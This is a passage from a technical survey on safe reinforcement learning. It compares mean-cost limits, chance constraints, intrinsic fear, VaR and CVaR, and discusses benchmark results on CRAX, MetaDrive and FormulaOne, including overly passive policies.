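Pr(C ≥ a) ≤ d/a.

When a = 4d, a policy reaches the bound of one quarter if it has no cost in three quarters of its episodes and a cost of exactly 4d in the rest.

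The multiplier update uses only the mean cost, so it can't distinguish rare large costs from frequent small ones. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, a policy incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Its mean cost is 10, which is below the limit of 25, so the update lowers the multiplier just as it would for a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode.

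Markov's inequality can also show that a policy has exceeded its cost budget. On the hard setting of MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming's standard learner exceeded a cost of 100 in 31.6% of test episodes. Its mean cost across all test episodes must therefore have been above 31.6, which is over the budget of 25.

A safety guarantee that holds with high probability may still limit only mean cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method runs during learning keeps its mean cost within the limit. That probability covers randomness in the learning process, not variation between episodes, so a single episode can exceed the limit by any amount.

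A designer could enforce a chance constraint by tightening the mean-cost limit. Limiting mean cost to 1 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes reach a cost of 100. But this limit also rejects a policy whose cost is 20 in every episode, even though that policy never comes near 100.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, measured the loss from enforcing a probability limit through mean cost, using a simulated power grid with a battery. The limit allowed the total cost of overloading the lines to exceed a threshold with a probability of at most 15%. Enforcing it through mean cost lowered the best achievable return from 4.464 to 4.455, or about 0.2%. The methods differed much more in how much data they needed. With 1,500 samples for each combination of state and action, the chance-constrained method found an acceptable policy in 59 of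 60 trials. The method based on mean cost found none at any sample size they tried up to 10,000.

### Why chance constraints are harder to train

Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of constraint. Some limit an average, such as mean cost. Their chance constraint limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. The strictest must hold with probability 1, for example by requiring total cost to stay within budget in every episode. The four invented policies from the discussion of mean cost, each with a mean cost of 20, show how these constraints differ.

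| Policy | Episode cost | Mean cost at most 25 | Cost above 100 in at most 5% of episodes | Cost at most 25 in every episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 20 always | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Single lapse | 20 always | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Erratic | 200 in 10% of episodes | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Breakdown | 1,000 in 2% of episodes | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The breakdown policy has by far the worst episodes but passes the chance constraint, which, like p, ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold. (CVaR does take this into account.)

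Training under a chance constraint is difficult because the effect of one unsafe step depends on the rest of the episode. A collision that adds 10 to the cost makes no difference to the outcome if the total ends at 40, but it is decisive if the total would otherwise have ended at 95. Lu and Yi deal with this by letting the policy see how much of the budget remains. The probability q of eventually exceeding the budget can then be calculated one step at a time:

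q(state, remaining budget) = average of q(next state, remaining budget − cost of this step).

A simpler approach limits the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, which is never lower than the probability of at least one unsafe step. This limit is again too cautious. If an agent enters a danger zone in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5 per episode, 50 times the probability of entering the zone.

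If the unsafe event can happen at most once per episode, the expected number of unsafe events per episode equals the probability of one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves this for a discounted version, in which an event at step t counts as γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so a policy whose catastrophes all happen at that step could meet a 1% limit on the discounted count with a true catastrophe rate of 2.7%.

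*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with one that only has to hold on average over time. Every policy that meets the original constraint also meets this one, but so do some unsafe policies. The paper therefore adds a safety margin, which preserves the original guarantee up to a chosen time.

Geibel and Wysotzki's 0-or-1 signal needs no such substitute, because its mean is p itself. Its weakness is that catastrophes become rare as the policy improves. If p is 1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains no catastrophe about 37% of the time, so the learner has no catastrophe to learn from. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained a learner with this signal on three tasks, aiming to keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit at or below 2%. Over the second half of training, the learner exceeded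 the cost limit in 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% of episodes.

Their own method, Canary, uses the mean and standard deviation of cost, which every episode helps to estimate. It relies on Cantelli's inequality: the probability that a quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is at most

σ² / (σ² + t²),

where σ is the standard deviation. For this to be 2% or less, t must be at least 7σ, so the mean cost has to lie seven standard deviations below the limit. Canary's rates were 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, all below the limit, at some cost in reward.

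The costs were far from normally distributed, so a margin of seven standard deviations is less cautious than it may seem. In one task, where a four-legged robot had a limited battery, the mean cost was typically about six standard deviations below the limit. A normal distribution would imply a violation rate of around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

### Leaving the choice to the user

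A designer can also leave the tradeoff between mean return and catastrophe rate p to users. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The steady policy dominates the rare-disaster policy, since both have a mean return of 10 but only the steady policy has p = 0. Someone who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to pick a dominated policy. Once dominated policies are removed, the remaining pairs of return and p form the *Pareto frontier*, and users can choose from it according to how much risk they will accept.

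The frontier can contain policies that no fixed penalty would select. Suppose a cautious policy has a mean return of 10.5 and p = 2.5%. Neither the steady nor the risky policy dominates it. But the risky policy scores higher than the cautious one when M is below 28, and the steady policy does when M is above 28. At M = 28, the cautious policy scores 9.8 and the other two score 10. A designer can therefore find the cautious policy by setting a 2.5% limit on p, but not by trying different penalties.

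Whether this matters depends on whether different episodes can use different policies. If they can, using the steady policy in half the episodes and the risky policy in the other half gives a mean return of 10.7 with the same p as the cautious policy (2.5%), so the mixture dominates the cautious policy. If every episode has to use the same policy, the cautious policy stays on the frontier and is the best choice for some users.

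Publishing the frontier between catastrophe rate and average return leaves open whose valuation of a catastrophe should count, because the company that chooses a point on the frontier may not be the one that suffers the catastrophe.

### A learned penalty for coming close

All the rules so far charge the agent for catastrophes or for unsafe steps. Intrinsic fear, the method that Lipton and colleagues developed for agents that forget past catastrophes, also charges for coming close to one. When a catastrophe happens, the method stores the states from the last few steps before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The number of steps is the *fear radius*. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states and gives each state s a danger score F(s) between 0 and 1. The agent then learns the value of an action from the target

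reward + γ × (best estimated value in the next state) − φ × F(next state),

where φ, the *fear factor*, sets the strength of the penalty. (Lipton and colleagues write λ for it.)

The agent incurs the penalty φ at every step it spends near danger, even if nothing goes wrong, whereas it incurs M once per catastrophe. A policy that passes safely along a cliff edge may therefore receive a larger total penalty from φ than one that falls off quickly.

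The penalty could therefore steer the agent away from the best policy. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. They assume that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and that the best policy under the original reward is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. If an agent finds the best policy under the penalized reward, its original reward, averaged per step, is at most

φ × ε

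below the best possible. With φ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step, or 5 points in an episode of 1,000 steps.

The proof compares two policies under the penalized reward. The penalty lowers the originally best policy's average return by at most φε. The policy that is best with the penalty scores at least as well as the originally best one, and removing the penalty can only raise its score.

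This argument holds only if the fear model gives no penalty outside the danger zone. A second theorem shows that the loss from errors in the fear model shrinks as its training data grow. Neither theorem limits p or guarantees that a neural network will find the best policy. The first bound is also of little use where good performance requires staying near danger. If the best policy spends half its time there and φ = 1, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.5 per step, which is half of the maximum reward.

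*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reports that a small fear radius didn't seem to help, because the penalty appeared only when catastrophe was already inevitable. A radius wider than seemed reasonable in advance often worked best.

### Should a catastrophe have a price?

Many people would object to any rule that assigns a finite value to a death, and Geibel and Wysotzki raised this objection in the case of the chemical plant. A limit on p seems to avoid the problem because the designer never has to state what a life is worth. A critic can answer that the limit still implies a finite value, which is given by the multiplier.

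The critic is right that setting any limit above zero means accepting some catastrophes in exchange for return. But the multiplier measures the return given up to meet the limit, not how bad the designer thinks a catastrophe is. In the example, it rose from 28 to 47 when the risky policy improved, although nobody's view of the harm had changed.

Taking the objection literally means making the catastrophe penalty M infinite. Every policy with a catastrophe rate p above zero then scores minus infinity, whether p is 0.001% or 50%, so the rule cannot rank these policies. The designer could instead compare policies on p first and use average return only to break ties. But this rule would choose a policy that returns 0 per episode with a catastrophe rate of 1.000% over one that returns 12 with a rate of 1.001%.

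A zero-tolerance rule, which accepts only p = 0, works well when a good policy satisfies it. In the example, it selects the steady policy and gives up only 1.4 points of mean return. If the steady policy were replaced by a parked car with a return of 0, the rule would select the parked car. Where every useful policy carries some risk, zero tolerance leaves only passive policies, and it leaves no policy at all if doing nothing is also dangerous, as it is for a car that stops on a motorway. Wachi and colleagues note, more mildly, that constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually make a policy safer but lower its reward, and that the choice of constraint should depend on how much safety the problem requires.

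Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a useful policy with p = 0 exists. One does for keeping a Pong paddle out of a forbidden strip, but probably not for driving in traffic, where the designer has to choose a limit above zero. How low it should be depends on how often the policy will run. A rate of 1% means one expected catastrophe in a hundred trips but 10,000 in a million. To expect fewer than one in a million trips, the designer needs a limit below 0.0001%.

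## What does a lower catastrophe rate cost in average return?

Choosing the steady policy over the risky one lowers mean return by 1.4 points. To measure the corresponding loss in a real benchmark, researchers train learners with and without a safety limit, or under limits of different strictness, and compare the resulting policies. A gap in return between two such policies may come from the safety limit or from poor settings for one of the learners. A policy with few catastrophes may also simply have stopped moving.

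### Safety and return in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, on CRAX. They trained each method for 500 million steps, with ten seeds, on eight robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, giving 24 combinations of task and difficulty. Each method's first score is the percentage of combinations in which its mean episodic cost was below the limit of 25. Its second score is its number of wins, meaning combinations in which it had the highest mean return of all the methods below the limit.

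| Method | How it treats cost | Combinations below the limit | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Subtracts it at an adjustable price | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the price with a feedback controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent how much budget remains | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 71% | 8 |
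| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy change while bounding mean cost | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 combinations, the most of any method, but won only two. P3O met it in 17 and won eight. The results for individual tasks only partly support the idea that P3O got higher returns by accepting more risk. Both methods were below the limit in 17 combinations. P3O had the higher return in 14 of them, and in seven of those 14 it also had the lower mean cost. On the middle level of Humanoid Height, for example, where a robot has to move forward under a low ceiling, P3O returned 2,311 at a mean cost of 4.5, against 1,703 at 5.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. Some of the seven differences are small enough to be due to chance.

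In other combinations, PPO-Lagrangian was safer than the cost limit required. On the middle level of Point Goal, where a robot visits a series of goals among hazards, it had a mean cost of 7.3 and a return of 16.7. P3O had a mean cost of 23.4, still within the limit, and a return of 64.1.

The sharp cutoff at 25 also affects both scores. P3O's seven failures had mean costs between 25.2 and 29.0, so none was far over the limit. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS returned 37.2 at a mean cost of 25.1 and was ineligible, while PPO-Lagrangian won with 34.3 at 24.9. A method designed to use its whole budget will end up close to 25, so chance partly determines whether it exceeds the limit.

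Neither score is a catastrophe rate. The 96% is a percentage of task and level combinations, so it doesn't directly measure the share of episodes that were safe. CRAX measures mean cost but doesn't report p, and limiting mean cost restricts p only loosely.

### What the limit costs on each task

The return of unconstrained PPO shows roughly how much return an agent can get when it ignores safety. Comparing it with the best return achieved while staying below the limit shows roughly how much return an agent gives up to meet the limit. This loss varies enormously.

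| Task and level | PPO return (mean cost) | Best return below the limit (method, mean cost) | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (PPO-Lagrangian, 12.0) | −55% |
| Point Circle, 1 | 127.0 (45.0) | 114.5 (CRPO, 24.7) | −10% |
| Point Circle, 3 | 127.5 (99.4) | 57.7 (FOCOPS, 24.0) | −55% |
| Spider Lift, 1 | 16.8 (59.5) | 16.6 (P3O, 12.1) | −1% |
| Spider Lift, 3 | 15.6 (135.9) | 0.1 (P3O, 1.4) | −99% |
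| Point Goal, 2 | 30.0 (97.3) | 73.3 (FOCOPS, 24.6) | +144% |

In Humanoid Velocity, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit, so reward and safety conflict directly. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the floor. Keeping two feet up barely lowers its return, but with four feet up, no method below the cost limit learned to walk. We can't tell from the results whether a safe gait exists that the learners failed to find. The scoring also has a weakness, since it counts a return of 0.1 as one of P3O's eight wins and a return of 0.0 as one of PPO-Lagrangian's 23 passes.

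In the last row, the learner with a safety limit got a higher return than PPO, which had no limit. A safety limit can't raise the best achievable return, because an unconstrained learner can also choose any policy that satisfies the limit. PPO must therefore have missed much better policies on that task. The percentages in the table compare the policies that particular algorithms found, and the limit may lower the best achievable return by more or less than those percentages.

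Changing only the limit gives a cleaner measure of the lost return. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Return fell on every task as the limit tightened, and it fell much more from 25 to 15 than from 35 to 25.

A perfect learner would show the same kind of pattern. Let R(d) be the highest possible mean return when mean cost may not exceed d. A designer who runs the best policy for 15 in half the episodes and the best policy for 35 in the other half has a mean cost of at most 25. The best policy for 25 must do at least as well as this mixture, so

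R(25) ≥ ½R(15) + ½R(35),

which rearranges to

R(25) − R(15) ≥ R(35) − R(25).

Each further cut of the same size therefore lowers average return by at least as much as the one before. The argument also holds for a limit on p, because p is an average over episodes too. The first reductions in the catastrophe rate should lower return the least, and a policy that is worse than it needs to be may be able to reduce its rate without losing any return.

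### Slower learning

Safer agents can also take longer to train. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets a limit χ on the probability that a training episode ends in a catastrophic failure, such as a running robot falling over. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the probability that a given action will lead to failure. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the agent's past experience, so the critic tends to overestimate the danger of unfamiliar actions.

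Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is above

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the previous round),

the agent draws again. If 100 draws produce no acceptable action, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 5% and a recent failure rate of 2%, ε is 0.0003, so the agent rejects any action with an estimated failure probability above 0.03%. A lower χ makes the check stricter still.

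Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. The bound equals χ, plus terms for sampling error and the size of the update, minus a term for the critic's built-in overestimate of the chance of failure. Lowering χ or making smaller updates lowers the bound, but smaller updates also slow the policy's improvement.

The allowance for the size of the update is

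√(2δ) × γ × A / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how far the policy may change and A is the largest difference in failure probability, in any state, between following the new policy for one step and following the old one. (Bharadhwaj and colleagues write ε_C for A.) With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the allowance is about 1,400 × A. If A is only 0.001, the allowance is 1.4, and a bound above 1 tells us nothing about a probability. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why safety slows learning than at predicting how many failures will occur.

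Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, in the long run, their method converges at least as fast as standard reinforcement learning, which also suggests that the delay is modest. In five simulated robot domains, they report that the method had up to 50% lower catastrophic failure rates during training than earlier safe-exploration methods, with competitive task performance.

CRAX contains some evidence on the same question, measured by cost. Tomilin and colleagues calculated the area under each method's return curve on the easiest levels, scaled so that reaching the best final return early gives a score close to 1. P3O had the highest average, 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID. P3O also exceeded the cost limit by the most during training on all but one task. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess during training was larger than the limit itself, although its final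 policy was within the limit.

PPO-PID learned the slowest of the three on average, but its overshoot was smaller than PPO-Lagrangian's on every task where either method exceeded the limit. This difference doesn't appear in the final results, but it could make PPO-PID's slightly slower learning worthwhile for a robot that trains in the real world.

### When tuning looks like a trade-off

PPO has a clip setting that controls how far the policy can change in one update. For each recent action, the algorithm computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. With a clip setting of 0.3, moving this ratio outside the range 0.7 to 1.3 brings no further gain in the training objective. With a setting of 0.1, the range is 0.9 to 1.1. The setting applies to both reward and cost and is not specific to safety.

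Tomilin and colleagues varied it on the easiest level of Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal past hazards. They trained for 300 million steps with three seeds.

| Method | Return (mean cost), clip 0.3 | Return (mean cost), clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) |

Lowering the clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1 more than doubled PPO-Lagrangian's return on this task, while mean cost stayed within one point of the limit. In the main CRAX comparison, which used 0.3, PPO-Lagrangian returned 26.6 and unconstrained PPO returned 64.5, which suggests that the safety limit reduces return by 59%. But at 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian returned more than unconstrained PPO had at 0.3. Unconstrained PPO might also improve at 0.1, but the sweep didn't include it, so how much the limit reduces return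 on this task remains unknown.

The ranking of safe methods also changes. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this clip setting, won all three levels of Point Push in the main comparison. In the sweep it returned 50.3 with its default settings, well below the other three methods at a clip of 0.1. The defaults, which came from software tuned for walking robots with no safety limit, may explain much of its success on this task.

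Better tuning can also improve both safety and return. On the easiest level of Reacher Reach, a robot arm has to touch a target without crossing hazards. Lowering P3O's clip setting raised its return from 28.9 to 116.4 and reduced its mean cost from 32.2, which was over the limit, to 22.1. A researcher who compared only the two final policies could easily attribute the improvement to a change of safety method when it came from better tuning.

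In other settings, greater safety does lower the return. PPO-Sauté discounts its remaining budget by a factor the designer chooses. On Point Goal, a factor of 0.95 gave a return of 36.9 at a mean cost of 99.8, while 0.999 gave a return of −0.6 at a mean cost of 0.2. The safer version's return was slightly below the 0 that a robot would get by never moving.

The starting policy also matters. On the hardest level of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step around hazards, learners that trained on that level from the start became too cautious and left much of their budget unused. Learners that started from an unconstrained policy made better use of it. But on Reacher Reach, starting from an unconstrained policy left every method except FOCOPS over budget.

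### A driving experiment where return and safety moved together

Tetteh and Fleming measured p as well as mean cost when they compared standard PPO-Lagrangian with the version that receives an image-based bonus. CLIP, the image-recognition model behind the bonus, compared every fourth frame with descriptions such as "the car is making safe forward progress along the road". A closer match produced a larger bonus, which was multiplied by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. Both versions used the same cost signal and budget.

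The Lagrange multiplier's update also used the model's matches with descriptions of danger. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the updates without this term, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any run, so the bonus is the main difference between the two learners.

MetaDrive's Easy, Medium and Hard settings differ in traffic density and map size. Tetteh and Fleming trained 3, 5 and 10 policies per method on them, respectively, and tested each policy for 50 episodes. The returns below exclude the bonus.

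| Setting | Catastrophe rate, standard → bonus | 95% interval for the change (points) | Mean return, standard → bonus | Mean cost, standard → bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% → 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 | −307 → −845 | 81.0 → 194.7 |
| Medium | 26.0% → 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 | −794 → −543 | 176.4 → 129.9 |
| Hard | 31.6% → 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 | −653 → −468 | 149.8 → 105.1 |

The catastrophe rate and mean return improved or worsened together except on Medium, where the change in the catastrophe rate could easily be chance. A lower catastrophe rate therefore doesn't seem to have required a lower mean return, although repeat runs vary enough to make the size of each change uncertain.

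This is probably because return already includes much of the cost. Across the 36 trained policies, mean return and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that lower cost may reflect reduced movement. If so, and if return mainly measured progress, cars with lower costs would also have had lower returns, and the correlation would have been positive.

A simpler explanation is that the simulator's reward subtracts points for collisions and for leaving the road. Tetteh and Fleming don't say whether it does, but the mean returns are hundreds of points below zero, which would be hard to explain without a large penalty. In each setting, the learner with the higher mean cost also has the lower mean return, by 4.1 to 5.4 points for each extra unit of cost. A penalty of about 5 points per unit of cost would fit these figures, though they don't prove that one exists.

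If there is such a penalty, the improvement on Hard may hide a loss of progress. Suppose the penalty is exactly 5 points per unit of cost. Adding it back to the mean returns gives

standard learner: −653 + 5 × 149.8 = 96

learner with the bonus: −468 + 5 × 105.1 = 57.5.

The remaining return should mostly reflect progress along the road, and it is 40% lower with the bonus. With a penalty of 4 points, it would instead be slightly higher with the bonus, at −48 compared with −54 without it. The answer therefore depends on the size of the penalty, and a benchmark could settle it by reporting progress separately.

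### Policies that barely move

Tetteh and Fleming looked for passive driving on Hard by counting the episodes with no cost and a return below 20. The learner with the bonus had 143 such episodes out of 500 (28.6%), and the standard learner had 26 out of 500 (5.2%).

Without these episodes, the learner with the bonus had 97 catastrophes in 357 episodes (27.2%), and the standard learner had 158 in 474 (33.3%). The gap shrinks from 12.2 percentage points to about 6, so passive driving could account for half of the improvement. This adjustment is rough, because the passive episodes may have been unusually dangerous ones in which waiting was sensible.

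The bonus may encourage cars to wait. In sample videos from Hard, the median confidence weight was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the bonus was probably close to a fixed amount per step, worth up to about 62 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. A car can collect this bonus without moving. No experiment has tested this explanation.

Passive policies are a bigger problem in FormulaOne, the racing task, whose route has seven stages. Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 test episodes on its hardest level, and no car completed even the first stage. They also recorded each car's path length and its net progress, which is how much closer it came to its current goal. The table gives the results for four of the six methods, including CPO, another safety-constrained learner.

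| Method | Catastrophe rate | Mean cost | Path length | Net progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety limit | 68.0% | 342.0 | 5.69 | 2.29 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 19.3% | 85.8 | 3.47 | 1.05 |
| CPO | 10.0% | 38.9 | 2.23 | 0.53 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with the weighted image bonus | 4.4% | 15.7 | 2.31 | 0.40 |

The learner in the last row has by far the lowest catastrophe rate, but it also made the least progress. Across all six methods, mean cost had a correlation of +0.991 with net progress and +0.977 with return, the reverse of the pattern in MetaDrive. In FormulaOne, a car earns reward by approaching the goal, and it meets more barriers as it does so.

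Movement explains only part of the difference in cost. PPO's mean cost is 22 times that of the learner with the bonus, but only about four times as high per unit of net progress (149 against 40). Even the fourfold difference is hard to interpret, because the barriers are about ten times as dense near the checkpoints, so cars that get further face more danger. The two methods that moved most account for much of the correlation. The other four had similar path lengths, yet the highest mean cost among them was 2.5 times the lowest.

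### Measures that expose passivity

Whether mean return reveals a passive policy depends on which behavior is rewarded. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, which introduced ShieldPPO, the risk-averse learners that had almost stopped moving could be identified by their low returns.

Return is a less useful measure when an agent can collect reward without making progress. In CRAX's Humanoid Height task, the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps of an episode therefore gets a return close to 1,000. On the middle level, FOCOPS had a mean cost of 6.9 and a return of 1,244, which is not far above what the robot could get by standing still.

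A bonus added during training causes the same problem if researchers leave it in the reported return. In FormulaOne, the PPO-Lagrangian learner with the weighted bonus had a return of 31.8 near the end of training, but a mean return of 0.06 when Tetteh and Fleming tested its policies without the bonus. A learner with an unweighted bonus had training returns of 63.8, 63.8 and 63.9 under cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and final mean costs of 33.8, 40.7 and 49.6. Almost all of the return under the limit of 25 was bonus, so the similar training returns are not evidence that tighter limits made the learner safer without reducing its return. None of the three versions met its limit.

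Direct measures of progress avoid this, but they detect different things. The number of completed stages is the easiest to understand, but it was zero for every FormulaOne policy, so it couldn't distinguish a car that had covered part of the first stage from one that had hardly started. Path length can, but it also increases when a car drives in circles. The learner with the weighted bonus travelled slightly further than CPO (2.31 against 2.23) but got less close to its goal, a difference that net progress captures.

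For tasks that an agent can finish, the clearest report divides episodes into those that succeed, those that end in catastrophe and those that do neither. A passive policy then has many episodes in the third group, like the timeouts on the lava maps. Researchers can also test a policy that does nothing and report its results beside the others. On Point Goal, this policy would have a return of 0 and, unless it started on a hazard, a cost of 0. It would then be below CRAX's cost limit and ahead of PPO-Sauté's most cautious version.

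## Why are risk-sensitive methods judged on their worst episodes?

Suppose a designer trains one learner to maximize mean return and another to avoid bad episodes. The first learns the risky policy and the second learns the steady policy. The second learner has a lower mean return, 10 compared with 11.4, although it does what the designer trained it to do.

A *risk-sensitive* method gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *Return Capping* (2025) describes a common way to train for CVaR, the mean return within the worst fraction α of episodes. The learner runs a batch of episodes and computes its update from only the worst fraction α. With α = 0.10, the other 90% only set the cutoff, so the update isn't designed to raise their returns.

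A fair test of a risk-sensitive method needs a number that describes the bad episodes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) lists variance, value at risk and CVaR among the common choices. Here all three describe variation among one policy's episodes, not variation between training runs.

### Variance

The variance of the return R is the mean squared distance from its average:

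Var(R) = mean of (R − mean return)².

The variance is 0 for the steady policy, 6.84 for the risky policy and 396 for the rare-disaster policy. Unlike mean return, variance therefore distinguishes the steady policy from the rare-disaster policy.

However, unusually good episodes raise the variance as much as unusually bad ones. A lucky policy that returns 10 in 95% of episodes and 22 in the other 5% also has a variance of 6.84. A designer who scores policies by mean return minus half the standard deviation would give the lucky policy 9.3 and the steady policy 10, and so would reject the lucky policy even though it never returns less than the steady one and sometimes returns much more. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that scores built from the mean and standard deviation can fail in this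 way.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is a percentile. For returns, where low values are bad,

VaR_α(R) = the smallest z for which Pr(R ≤ z) ≥ α.

At α = 0.10, the steady policy has a VaR of 10. The risky policy has a VaR of 12, because only 5% of its episodes return less than that. VaR at this level therefore ranks the risky policy first, and would still do so if its catastrophic episodes returned −1,000,000 instead of 0.

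Sarykalin and colleagues see some merit in leaving out the extreme tail, as VaR does. When the tail is poorly modeled, VaR is less sensitive to the model's errors, and estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR. They also note that a limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint. Apart from borderline cases, requiring VaR at α = 0.05 to be at least 10 means that at most 5% of episodes may return less than 10.

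VaR can also mislead when risks are combined. Suppose two robots work independently, and each loses 100 points in 4% of episodes and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.05, each robot's VaR is 0. But the chance that at least one loses 100 points is 7.8%, so the VaR of their combined loss is 100. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives this defect as one reason to prefer CVaR, which doesn't have it.

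### CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote about investment portfolios, but their measure works for any quantity that varies by chance. For returns,

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_u(R) du,

which is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals mean return.

To calculate it, sort the episodes from the lowest return upwards, stop at the fraction α, and take the mean. For the risky policy at α = 0.10, the worst tenth consists of the 5% of episodes that return 0 and another 5% that return 12:

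(0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 12) / 0.10 = 6.

The second 5% is taken from the identical episodes that make up 95% of the total. Many descriptions of CVaR skip this step and define it as the mean of all returns at or below VaR. For the risky policy, that definition includes every episode and gives 11.4. Averaging only the returns strictly below VaR gives 0.

These rules agree when returns vary continuously, the case Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in 1999. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warned that the definitions can differ when the distribution has jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the definition to such cases.

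The distribution of benchmark results always has jumps, because the number of test episodes is finite. With 50 episodes and α = 0.05, CVaR averages the worst two and a half episodes, so the third-worst gets half weight. Rounding to a whole number of episodes can change α noticeably. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trains one method with extra weight on the worst tenth of each batch. A batch has eight episodes, so the worst tenth becomes the single worst episode, which is an eighth of the batch.

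Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is a way to find CVaR without finding VaR first. Written for returns, it is

CVaR_α(R) = the maximum over c of [c − (1/α) × mean of max(c − R, 0)].

Here c is a reference return, and any amount by which an episode falls short of it is multiplied by 1/α. For the risky policy at α = 0.10, the bracket equals 0.5c while c is between 0 and 12, and it falls once c passes 12. The maximum is therefore 6, reached at c = 12, and the VaR is also 12.

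The formula helps because, for a fixed c, the learner only has to minimize the average shortfall below c. That shortfall depends on the whole episode's return, so the best action may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. *Return Capping* adds this running total to the state, much as Lu and Yi give their policy its remaining budget as an input.

CVaR is useful here because the returns of a policy that usually succeeds and occasionally fails badly are far from normally distributed. It would add little if they were normal. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that, for normally distributed losses and a binding requirement on the mean, minimizing variance, VaR or CVaR selects the same portfolio. The rare-disaster policy has a CVaR of −188 at α = 0.01, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have a CVaR of about −43.

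Readers also have to check which convention a paper uses for the CVaR level. Rockafellar and Uryasev measure losses and use 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for the worst 10%, 5% and 1%. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) follows the same convention, while *ACReL* (2021) measures returns and uses α for the worst fraction itself. A "CVaR at 0.95" for the risky policy could therefore be 0, the mean of its worst 5% of episodes, or about 11.4, the mean of its worst 95%.

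### How α changes the ranking

For α of at least 0.05, the risky policy's CVaR is

12(α − 0.05)/α,

and for smaller α it is 0. The steady policy's CVaR is always 10.

| α | Steady | Risky | Rare-disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 | −188 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | −28 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6 | −8 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 11.4 | 10 |

By CVaR, the steady policy is better than the risky one below α = 0.30 and worse above it. The same episodes could therefore support opposite conclusions in a paper that reports CVaR at 0.20 and one that reports it at 0.50.

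Rewriting the formula shows what the designer is choosing:

12(α − 0.05)/α = 12 − 0.05 × (12/α).

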